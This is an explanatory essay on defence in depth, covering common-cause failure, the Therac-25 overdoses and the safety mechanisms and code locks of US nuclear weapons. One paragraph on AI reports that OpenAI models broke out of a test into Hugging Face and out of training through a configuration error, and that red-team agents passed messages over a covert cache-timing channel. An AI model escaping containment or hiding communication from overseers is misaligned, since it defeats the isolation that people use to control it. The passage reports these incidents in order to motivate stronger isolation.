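# Defence in depth for extreme security: airgaps, tamper-resistant hardware, physical interlocks and self-destruct mechanisms

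## What defence in depth means and when extra layers help

Defence in depth means placing several barriers in sequence, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The phrase comes from military strategy. Engineers and people who guard valuable secrets have adopted the approach, with engineers using it for things that must not go wrong even once, such as a reactor core, a nuclear weapon or a rocket flying near a city. They use several barriers because nobody can build a single barrier that never fails, or prove that a given barrier never will.

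The most developed version of defence in depth comes from nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group, describes five levels. The first is careful design and construction, which should prevent the plant from behaving abnormally. The second is control and protection systems, which deal with the abnormalities that occur anyway. If those fail, the third level, dedicated safety systems, handles the accidents the designers planned for. The fourth is accident management, which has to cope with anything worse. The fifth is the off-site emergency response, which limits the harm from radioactive material that has already escaped.

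The IAEA's short definition of defence in depth refers to "consecutive and independent levels of protection". Establishing that the levels are independent is harder than counting them. The 1996 report also states that having several layers does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. This rule is easy to break because a missing spare barrier changes nothing on an ordinary day, so there is little pressure to put it back.

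Accident researchers often draw barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, a picture that goes back to the psychologist James Reason. The holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this picture to AI safety. The picture is useful if one remembers that the holes need not be in random places, since they line up from the start when they all have the same cause.

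### Four tools

An airgapped system has no network connection to the outside, so an attacker on the internet cannot connect to it. People still need to move data in and out, and each method gives an attacker a possible way in. Some sites use a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. There may also be covert channels, which are unintended paths for information, such as heat, sound or radio emission.

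Tamper-protected hardware comes in several strengths. Tamper-evident hardware shows signs of intrusion, such as a broken seal, which help only if somebody checks for them. Tamper-resistant hardware makes intrusion harder. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts to intrusion by erasing or disabling something.

An interlock physically prevents an action until a stated condition holds. For example, the interlock in a microwave oven stops it from running with the door open. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, also has one. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how the collider's access system ties people's entry to the state of the machine. Designers try to make interlocks fail-safe, so that a broken part leaves the system in its harmless state. If the beam can run only when a door switch carries current, a cut wire stops the beam.

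A self-destruct mechanism destroys the protected thing, or its ability to do harm, before the harm can happen. It may use explosives, but for secrets it is usually zeroization, the deliberate, fast erasure of keys or data. Self-destruction does damage even when it works as designed, so a false trigger (the mechanism acting when there was no threat) does more harm than a false alarm from an interlock, which mostly causes delay.

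The right tool depends on whether the aim is to prevent an action or to keep a secret. A dangerous action can often be stopped at the last moment, and doing nothing is usually safe. Once someone has taken a copy of a secret, however, no barrier can bring it back, and the owner may not notice because the original is still in place. Erasing the secret in time keeps it from the thief, but the owner loses it too unless there is a backup, which also has to be guarded.

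### What another barrier buys

If a barrier fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and an independent barrier of the same quality stands behind it, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Each further independent barrier of this quality divides the risk by another thousand. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* does a similar calculation for AI safety techniques that each fail once in 100 times. Using five of them instead of one reduces the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in ten billion, if their failures are independent.

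These numbers are accurate only if the barriers fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several barriers at once. In a nuclear plant, the obvious candidates are fire, flood and earthquake. Any of them can start an accident and also disable the equipment for coping with it, according to the IAEA report. Its remedy for fire includes separate fire zones and physical distance between redundant safety systems. Nuclear engineers have had guidance on modelling common-cause failures since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

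The simplest model uses one extra number. Let β be the fraction of a barrier's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other barrier. Then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

The left-hand term is the probability that a shared cause makes both barriers fail together, and the squared term is the probability that both fail independently. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.0001 and the squared term is 0.00000081. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 times, even though nine in ten of each barrier's failures are independent. Simply multiplying the two barriers' failure probabilities gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred.

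A third barrier of the same kind hardly helps. If the shared cause defeats all three, the 0.0001 stays the same and the total falls by less than one per cent. Halving β would cut the risk roughly in half. So once a system has two decent barriers, it usually helps more to make them different from each other than to add a copy.

It is hard to make layers different enough to fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separate teams writing the same program would make separate mistakes. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also reports a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which five AI coding agents, running 23 different models,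 produced 48 versions of the original program in three languages. They also found substantial common-mode failure. A different supplier or author is therefore weak evidence of a low β, while a different physical principle is better evidence because a software bug cannot damage a steel bolt.

Sometimes no independent barrier is available. The IAEA report's example is the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. In such cases, designers can only make the one barrier very good, through the choice of materials, regular inspection and extra margins.

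### What another barrier costs

Every barrier that can stop a wrong action can also stop a right one. If each of n interlocks wrongly blocks a legitimate action with probability q, and they do so independently, the action fails with probability

1 − (1−q)ⁿ

For small q, this is close to n times q, so it grows with every barrier, while common-cause failures make the benefit level off. The table uses p = 0.001, β = 0.1 and q = 0.01.

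| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause | Legitimate action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.008 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1.000 in 10,000 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1.000 in 10,000 | 4.9% |

Going from two barriers to five barely improves the figure in the third column and more than doubles the one in the last. Shared causes reduce this second effect slightly, because interlocks that tend to block wrongly on the same occasions disrupt fewer occasions in total. Whether a blocked action matters depends on the system. A laboratory can reset an interlock and try again, while a weapon or an emergency cooling pump may get only one chance.

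Nuclear weapon designers call this the "Always/Never" problem, because the weapon must always work when its owners want it to and never otherwise. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how it slowed safety work in the United States. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, wanted to add a switch to missile warheads that would sense whether the warhead was in flight. The Army objected that another switch would reduce reliability. This was correct, and the dispute was over how much reliability to give up. Sandia later put much of its effort into strong links, which are switches that stay open in accidents.

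### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, is the standard example of what happens when designers replace a different kind of barrier with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from regulators' files, lawsuits and letters.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it to work in two modes. For shallow tumours, it treated the patient with electrons, using magnets to spread the beam to a safe intensity. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the filter was out of place, the patient received a massive overdose.

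The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against this. On the Therac-25, AECL left many of them out and relied on software checks, so the computer that positioned the turntable also checked its position. For a software fault, β was now close to one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six known massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The best evidence that the missing interlocks mattered comes from the Therac-20. It contained the software error behind the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences.

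AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the machine gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justification, and excluded programming errors. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty microswitch but could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch assembly and claimed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner suggest that the figure may have come from multiplying the switch's failure rate by those of the other interlocks, which is the first calculation above with the main hazard left out. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent sensor for the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time, and four more overdoses followed.

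The operators were a weak last barrier, through little fault of their own. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Nearly all were harmless, and a single keystroke resumed treatment after most of them. At Hamilton the display showed "no dose" each time the machine stopped, and the operator resumed treatment four times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single dose. False alarms also train people to override the barrier, a harm that the blocked-action formula leaves out.

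In 1987 regulators in the United States and Canada told AECL to advise its customers to stop routine use until the company had corrected the machine. AECL added the turntable sensor and a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should count software as a single component, however many checks it contains. This advice is not followed everywhere. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

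### Accidents and opponents

Tiny probabilities are hard to establish even without an attacker. It takes about three million trials without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that something fails less than once in a million times. Weaver relates that Sandia's safety engineers faced this problem in the late 1960s, when too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistically meaningful conclusion. A probability can be calculated from a model without trials, but a model covers only what its makers thought of. When an electrical fault damaged the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, helium escaped substantially faster than in the maximum credible incident of an earlier risk analysis, according to Sakharov.

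Safety means preventing accidents, while security means protecting against an opponent who adapts, which makes estimates of failure probabilities doubtful. A lock that one passer-by in 1,000 could open by luck gives no protection against a person who has copied the key. An opponent looks for the weakest route, tries again after failing, and can cause the coincidences that an accident analysis treats as rare, for instance by cutting a power line that two alarms share. The chance that two barriers both fail therefore depends on who is attacking, what they know and how much they will spend, and a good record may mean only that nobody competent has tried.

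Gregoire's *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that physical layers such as fences, doors and sensors are also not independent, because they all detect or delay an intruder and so depend on somebody responding. If the guards do not come, the intruder will eventually get past every fence. Layers still help against an opponent when they demand different skills or give the guards longer to arrive, but any estimate of how much they help is mostly guesswork. It is more honest to name the attacker that a system should withstand. Security Level 5, the subject of a draft standard for AI data centres, is defined this way, as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable states.

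AI developers and researchers now study these methods to keep model weights secret and to restrict what the models themselves can do. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some models have also become skilled enough at hacking to count as adaptive opponents inside the barrier. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Security experts interviewed for Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026) said that airgapped testing may now be essential. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut off internet access for its most advanced models during training. Even then a model found a way out through a configuration error in September,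 according to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), and OpenAI paused the training until 1 October. Agents that OpenAI set to attack its own defences also found a covert channel, passing messages to one another through the timing of a processor's memory cache. OpenAI wrote that raising its research environments to the new standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

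## How US nuclear weapons are kept from detonating by accident

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out of it. On one of them, a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that became public in 2013, and called the switch "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". It was one of four safety mechanisms on the bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One of the others had no effect in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated the other two.

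The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises Sandia's investigation of how this happened. Lanyards normally pulled safing pins out of the bombs as a step in arming them. When the aircraft broke apart, the lanyards pulled the pins, and both bombs began their fuzing sequence. The first bomb's parachute opened, and it landed nearly intact with its arming switch still on "safe". The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but, by luck, also broke the contacts it needed to fire.

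The break-up was a common-cause failure, since one event defeated two barriers. It also resembled an attack, because the bombs left the aircraft, lost their pins and fell. Some weapons of the period had sensors for acceleration or air pressure, but Weaver points out that such a sensor has no obvious way to distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one.

The switch that held was not especially reliable. Many switches of this type ran on small motors powered by 28 volts from the aircraft, so a loose wire could operate them. Jones knew of several weapons that flew with the switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 25 such switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981. The failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many were in service, but this is a poor record for a last barrier.

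### Sealed weapons

For most of the 1950s a crash like this would probably not have threatened a nuclear explosion, because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb. The material was in a removable capsule, stored in its own container, that someone inserted during the flight to the target. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, since no complete weapon existed until the last moment. The protection weakened in 1952 with the introduction of bombs that used a motor to insert the capsule, because an accident could run the motor while the capsule was on board.

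From 1957 the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, which leave the factory with the nuclear material already inside. The military wanted weapons it could use at once if attacked by surprise. Sealed weapons also needed less maintenance and exposed workers to less radiation. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that missiles had to use sealed warheads because nobody can insert a capsule of nuclear material in flight. Since the nuclear material was no longer kept apart from the rest of the weapon, switches had to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation.

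In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", noting that four separate control mechanisms had to operate first. That August an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". The Goldsboro accident happened less than two and a half years later. The Joint Chiefs had counted the mechanisms correctly, but having four was reassuring only if they did not fail together.

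Others were less confident even then. A 1959 Sandia study concluded that anyone who kept weapons ready for use was "playing percentages". Another early study, which Weaver describes, put the chance that a weapon in storage would ever go off at one in ten million, but the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off once the weapons were on aircraft at one in five per decade.

### A standard that nobody could test

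Two more B-52 crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, forced the government to decide what risk it would accept. Neither caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered radioactive material widely. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission a letter setting two limits, now known as the Walske criteria. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions.

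Under normal conditions, the weapon must remain fully reliable. Under abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it may break but must not detonate. Both limits apply until the weapon receives its prearm signal, which precedes final arming. A detonation counts if it releases more energy than four pounds of TNT. Walske also required that if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million.

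The accident limit applies to the chance of a nuclear detonation once an accident has already happened. Some earlier calculations had also included the chance of the accident itself, and the limit ended that confusion. Between 1950 and 1980, US nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents. If every weapon had met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about one in 31,000, counting one weapon per accident.

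None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear detonation, but this is weak evidence that the weapons met Walske's limit. With 95 per cent confidence, 32 trials without a failure show only that the risk per accident is below about nine per cent, which is some 90,000 times the limit. The evidence is weaker still because several of the accidents involved bombs with no capsule inserted.

Tests could not supply the missing evidence. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 per cent confidence that one part of the safety system fails less than once in 1,000 times. That result would apply to only one set of conditions, and such tests often destroy the hardware. Wolfgang estimates that engineers would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts to check a failure rate of one in a million directly,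 far more than the weapons themselves would ever use.

Analysts had relied on fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of small failures lead to a large one. Stevens (2001), who led Sandia's work on a new approach, describes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* the frustration of the staff who had to study them. He recalls that the analyses usually gave probabilities such as 10⁻¹¹, although no data could exist to support them. His staff tried the method on the wiring of a hypothetical electric stove, which had switches comparable to those in early weapons but required no security clearance. Sandia's fastest scientific computer found far too many potential failure paths for anyone to examine.

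### The burned board room

Worse, some of the fault trees' assumptions were false. Engineers had relied on damage from the accident itself to make the weapon safe. They assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood write that neither assumption had a technical basis. A short to ground could instead spread damage to other circuits.

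Between 1969 and 1972 Sandia tested how the materials behaved when heated. Stevens had hoped to use the results in a handbook that would let designers calculate how each component behaves in a fire. For the first two years the laboratory tested bare components, such as plastic coatings for copper wire, and then circuit boards sealed in plastic. Plastic is an insulator, but every sealing plastic that Sandia tested charred within some range of temperature and time, and the char conducted electricity. Designers therefore had to expect short circuits between neighbouring wires. The handbook was impossible because a circuit diagram no longer described the circuit once it had burned.

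One of the failed boards came from a weapon that had just entered production. A very high current in its ground circuit had left char and splattered metal, which connected circuits that should have stayed separate. Sandia asked the government to stop production and recall the few units already built, and added fuses to the design.

The safety engineers collected the hardware ruined in their tests in what became known as the "burned board room" and showed it to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials. According to Weaver, the exhibits showed that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch and that impact or stray current could force switches closed. He presents the new design philosophy as the result of these tests, but Stevens dates its central idea to mid-1969, before most of the results were in. The tests may therefore have done more to persuade people of the idea than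 to produce it.

Fault trees had failed to show how a weapon would behave in a fire, so Sandia asked instead whether it would behave as engineers had predicted. That question was much easier to answer, because the engineers could choose a few parts, make their behaviour depend on simple physics and ignore what happened to the rest. Stevens wanted to be able to put the parts on a table, state what each would do and invite sceptics to prove him wrong.

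### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia called the result Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. In ENDS, isolation means placing the parts a weapon needs to detonate inside an exclusion region, which a barrier protects from outside energy. The barrier forms a complete metal enclosure, so it keeps out lightning, stray current and the aircraft's own power supply.

The barrier has to let some energy in when the president orders an attack, so its gate is a rugged mechanical switch called the strong link. The strong link opens only for a signal that is very unlikely to arise by accident, a principle known as incompatibility. The old switches lacked this protection because they operated on 28 volts of direct current, which a damaged aircraft is likely to supply. Designers also avoid other common forms of power, such as the 440-volt supply used in industry.

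No barrier or strong link survives every fire. ENDS therefore includes a weak link, a part that the weapon cannot fire without and that fails early and permanently, a principle called inoperability. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators, made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the "thermal race" between the weak and strong links to one between an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock. In one of Donnell's examples, the capacitor fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and the strong link at 1,100°F (about 590°C). By the time the strong link might fail, the capacitor can no longer set off the weapon.

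These features are passive, meaning that nothing has to detect the accident or respond to it, whereas a car's airbag helps only if a sensor triggers it. The weak link resembles a self-destruct mechanism in that it destroys part of the weapon, but a false trigger is unlikely because melting a capacitor takes real heat.

### The unique signal

The signal that opens a strong link is a sequence of two kinds of pulse. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a maze with no way back, where each step has one right turn and one wrong turn. A correct pulse moves the mechanism forward one step, and a wrong one locks it in the safe position. Plummer and Greenwood give 24 steps as a common length. There are 2²⁴ sequences of that length, or nearly 17 million, so random pulses would have less than one chance in ten million of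 opening the strong link.

Accidental pulses are not random, however. The layout of the wiring may favour repetition or regular alternation, and nobody can work out these tendencies in advance for a whole aircraft. Designers therefore choose a sequence that mixes repeats and changes, so that any regular pattern produces a wrong pulse sooner than random pulses would. Random pulses are then the worst case, and the calculation above is valid.

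The equipment between the crew and the strong link should not store the sequence. It passes on one pulse at a time, so even if it burns or short-circuits, it has no correct sequence to send. Engineers therefore do not have to show how all the cables and computers would behave in a crash. The rule has exceptions. Mueller and colleagues describe a weapon with a buffer that holds the signal until the weapon is released, so that the crew can cancel an attack and land safely. They warn that this makes the buffer critical to safety.

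The sequence is usually not secret. It is meant to prevent accidents, including those caused by what Mueller and colleagues call the "friendly fiddler". Permissive action links, a type of code lock, guard against thieves.

Some aircraft used a keyboard to enter the signal because one was already on board. The signal for one strong link had 47 steps, too many for a person to type reliably under pressure, so the crew typed eight characters and a device expanded them into the full sequence. Mueller and colleagues object that this device already contained part of the information needed to produce the signal. Eight characters from a set of sixteen allow only 4.3 billion combinations, far fewer than the roughly 141 trillion possible sequences of 47 two-way choices.

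Almost all of the sequences that the expansion scheme could not transmit were harmless ones that would have locked the strong link. They included simple alternation, which some accidents are likely to produce. Malfunctions at the keyboard end therefore had fewer ways to end safely. Most of the eight-character combinations also expanded to the wrong number of steps, and some of these could have left the strong link part of the way to opening.

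Mueller and colleagues conclude that no keyboard can satisfy both the safety engineers and the people who have to type the sequence. They recommend storing the whole sequence on a component, such as a memory key or a card, that stays physically separate from the equipment until the crew inserts it. This is similar to the removable capsule used in earlier weapons, except that the component holds information instead of nuclear material.

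### Are two strong links independent?

A single strong link cannot meet the accident limit, because engineers are prepared to claim only about one failure in 1,000 for it. The solution, Wolfgang explains, is to put two in series. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A third safety device, which engineers do not expect to survive an accident, brings the figure for normal conditions to one in a billion. These figures match Walske's exactly, but they depend on the devices failing independently, so independence is the fourth principle of ENDS.

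The two strong links must fail almost independently, because their failure rates multiplied together already equal the maximum allowed risk. By the common-cause formula, the risk doubles if just one in 1,000 of each strong link's failures has a cause that also defeats the other. No test programme could measure a fraction that small, because it would have to observe thousands of failures.

Designers try to make shared causes of failure implausible. The two strong links usually contain different mechanisms and require different signals, one expressing human intent and the other depending on the weapon's trajectory. Brewer's further measures include different materials, different forms of energy and separate design teams. Using separate teams is probably the weakest of these measures, given how often programmers working separately made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

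Real weapons have fallen short of the ideal. Plummer and Greenwood report that the two strong links did not always have separate weak links, because there was too little space or no acceptable second type. In the first generation, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could damage a strong link before the capacitor failed. The detonator cables were also a weakness, because they had to pass through the barrier, and in a severe accident stray energy could have reached them without passing through either strong link. The Livermore laboratory later developed a strong link at the detonator, which keeps a small explosive pellet out of line until the signal arrives.

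Fire remains the most important shared cause of failure, since it will eventually weaken both strong links however different they are. Wolfgang accepts that their protection then falls to some unknown level, and that the weak link alone has to meet the one-in-a-million requirement. In a long fire, the calculation with two strong links therefore no longer applies, and safety depends on the weak link melting before the strong links fail. This claim is simpler and probably stronger, since melting points are well known, but the heat still has to reach the weak link in time.

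Sandia's engineers differ on whether compliance with Walske's limits can be guaranteed. Weaver writes that a properly implemented design can assure both limits in any accident. Brewer states that the limits cannot be proved and that Sandia "asserts" compliance on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. Brewer's wording is more accurate. The one-in-a-million figure is best read as a design target that forces engineers to look for shared causes of failure. To help find them, Sandia has had a separate assessment group since 1968, with its own funding and managers, which can challenge any aspect of a design.

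The accident record does not settle the matter either, because the most recent accident on Weaver's list was in 1980, and even in 1990 only half of the stockpile had ENDS.

### Always and never

Every strong link and weak link sits in the path of the firing signal, so each can also stop an authorised detonation, which is the "always/never" problem again. A strong link that locks after one wrong pulse will also lock if a genuine signal arrives garbled. The parts are also hard to make. An electrical strong link for a submarine warhead has 250 pieces of 180 different kinds, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, and people assemble such mechanisms by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

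Military commanders weighed safety against reliability differently from the engineers. General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, wrote in 1959 that the chance of an accidental detonation was "extremely remote" and asked for a balance between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". Both sides objected to the lanyards, however. Power disliked them for operational reasons, and after Goldsboro, Sandia's analysts wanted them removed as quickly as possible.

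They disagreed more sharply about the weapons already in service. Almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed changes to fully meet the new principles, and both the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for them. A formal review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict what it would take to set off any of the weapons in certain accidents, or even say how unsafe a given weapon was. Senior officials reasoned that no accidental detonation had ever occurred, and decided on more studies and gradual replacement. Sandia's safety experts saw this as a "laissez-faire" attitude. The accident record also could not support the officials' conclusion.

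The experts then identified four weapons that needed "time urgent" attention, among them the B28 and B53 bombs. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, and some changes followed. R. N. Brodie of Sandia still listed the same four weapons as a concern in a 1987 history of the programme.

Safety improvements depended on new models replacing old ones, and new models stopped coming when the Cold War ended. In 1998 the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links that required a unique signal, and these were hard to add because the older firing systems had no room for them. The end of underground nuclear testing also made the laboratories unwilling to certify large changes to the explosive package. Engineers who began work on a refurbished submarine warhead in the mid-2000s had to find out why their predecessors had made particular choices, because many of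 the people who knew had left. In 2014 Weaver reported that planners had shelved larger safety improvements to the B61-12 bomb because of the projected cost and development time.

A change in how the military used the weapons required no new hardware and worked much faster. The bombers that crashed at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule were all flying armed patrols under airborne alert, which protected part of the force from a surprise attack on its bases. The United States gave up that protection when it cancelled airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. Other weapons stayed fully assembled and ready for use on the ground and at sea. Brodie concluded that as long as they did, the United States could not claim "in an absolute sense" to be doing everything possible for their safety.

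## Code locks that disable a stolen nuclear weapon

Strong links offer little protection against a thief, because the signal that opens them is usually not secret. The United States therefore also built code locks, called permissive action links (PALs), into many of its weapons. A PAL stops the weapon from arming until someone enters a secret number.

The details of these locks are classified. Much of what is public comes from a page at Columbia University by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who drew on books, congressional hearings and declassified papers. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, says that he has never held a security clearance, and he identifies his guesses.

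### Bombs on other countries' aircraft

Around 1960 a team of American inspectors visited NATO airfields in Germany and Turkey. Aircraft carrying working US nuclear weapons stood on the runways with German or Turkish pilots in the cockpits, ready to take off at the first warning. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb. Bellovin's source for this story admits that the exact details are "hazy".

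By law, only the president could authorise the use of these weapons. Members of Congress asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. They also worried that commanders at the front might fire nuclear weapons on their own initiative if a larger army was about to overrun them. Allied governments could also be unstable. During a revolt by French generals, France detonated a nuclear device in Algeria to keep it from the rebels.

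President Kennedy ordered the installation of PALs on 6 June 1962 in the memorandum NSAM-160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962). The order covers every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those held by US forces. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) therefore goes too far in concluding that PALs were meant to deal with physical capture and "had nothing to do with our own launch officers".

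Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a PAL might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a single deranged person, meet the legal requirements of US control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis, and make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Unauthorised use by American troops in Europe was therefore a concern from the start. Concern about bomber and long-range missile crews in the United States led to new controls only in the 1970s, although one general who had served under Thomas Power at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) recalled worrying that Power "was not stable".

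Wiesner gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at about $23 million, which covered everything assigned to NATO and was due for completion in August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the work the highest national priority (US National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

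The armed forces had opposed PALs, partly because they resented the implication that they could not be trusted and partly because they feared the locks would make weapons less reliable. According to Bellovin, the generals accepted the locks because they could then station weapons near the front line without the Soviet army gaining usable bombs if it broke through. The greater risk of capture there offset some of the safety that the locks added.

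### From three digits to twelve

The earliest locks were mechanical. Some blocked the space where a firing component had to go, and others interrupted a circuit or covered the arming controls. Later locks were electromechanical, and the ones after those were at least partly electronic. The table follows Bellovin's list.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Later versions let two people hold half the code each |
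| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | For missiles; the crew plugs in a portable device |
| Category B | Unclear | For bombs; the crew can work it from the cockpit, relock the weapon and change the code; later models limit wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limits wrong tries; possibly just a late Category B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, including ones that disarm or disable the weapon |
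| Category F | 12 digits | Otherwise similar to Category D |

A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who could try one every five seconds would get through all of them in about 14 hours. A limit on wrong tries prevents this. If a lock allowed ten tries (the real number is not public), a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 1,000 against four digits and one in 100,000 against six. Twelve digits would reduce the chance to one in 100 billion, which is far lower than protection against guessing requires, so a twelve-digit code probably also serves some other purpose. The limit also adds a new kind of false trigger, because a crew that mistypes the code too often disables its own weapon.

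Splitting the code between two people enforces the two-person rule, but a four-digit code is short for this, because someone who holds two of the digits has only 100 possibilities left to try. Being able to change the code also matters, because anyone who remembers the old one from a past crisis or posting can then no longer use it.

With Category D, headquarters can unlock a chosen group of weapons with one transmission while the others stay locked. A training code produces a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking anything. In a 1987 book chapter that Bellovin cites, Donald Cotter mentions "violent or nonviolent methods" of destroying a warhead or making it permanently useless. Bellovin has seen a report that the violent method uses an explosive charge to deform the plutonium core, but he could not confirm it.

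### Making the weapon useless instead of the lock unbreakable

A thief can get past a code lock by finding the code or by bypassing the lock, as a car thief does when hot-wiring the ignition. Bypassing was the greater danger for early PALs, which designers had simply attached to the weapon's wiring. They first responded by making the lock hard to reach. In a design from January 1961, the crew entered the code at a socket on the outside of the bomb, which a cable connected to a decoder deep inside. Anyone bypassing the decoder would have to take the bomb apart and reassemble it. On some weapons, designers also disguised the switch so that nobody could tell its function without the manual.

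Hiding a lock delays a thief, but someone who has got away with the weapon may have plenty of time. Wiesner recognised this in 1962, writing that the equipment then available could not fully protect a seized weapon, and that full protection would require a mechanism to make the weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

Scientists at the Livermore laboratory were already working on one. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, whose book *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) Bellovin quotes at length, write that in 1961 the laboratory chose to make the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with the PAL, rather than attempt an indestructible lock. By 1964 it had demonstrated that this would work. Weapons with Category D and F PALs use the finished design. After too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass, the weapon stops working and has to go back to the factory for reassembly.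 Dan Caldwell describes a protective skin around the PAL or the whole weapon that causes irreparable damage if someone pierces it.

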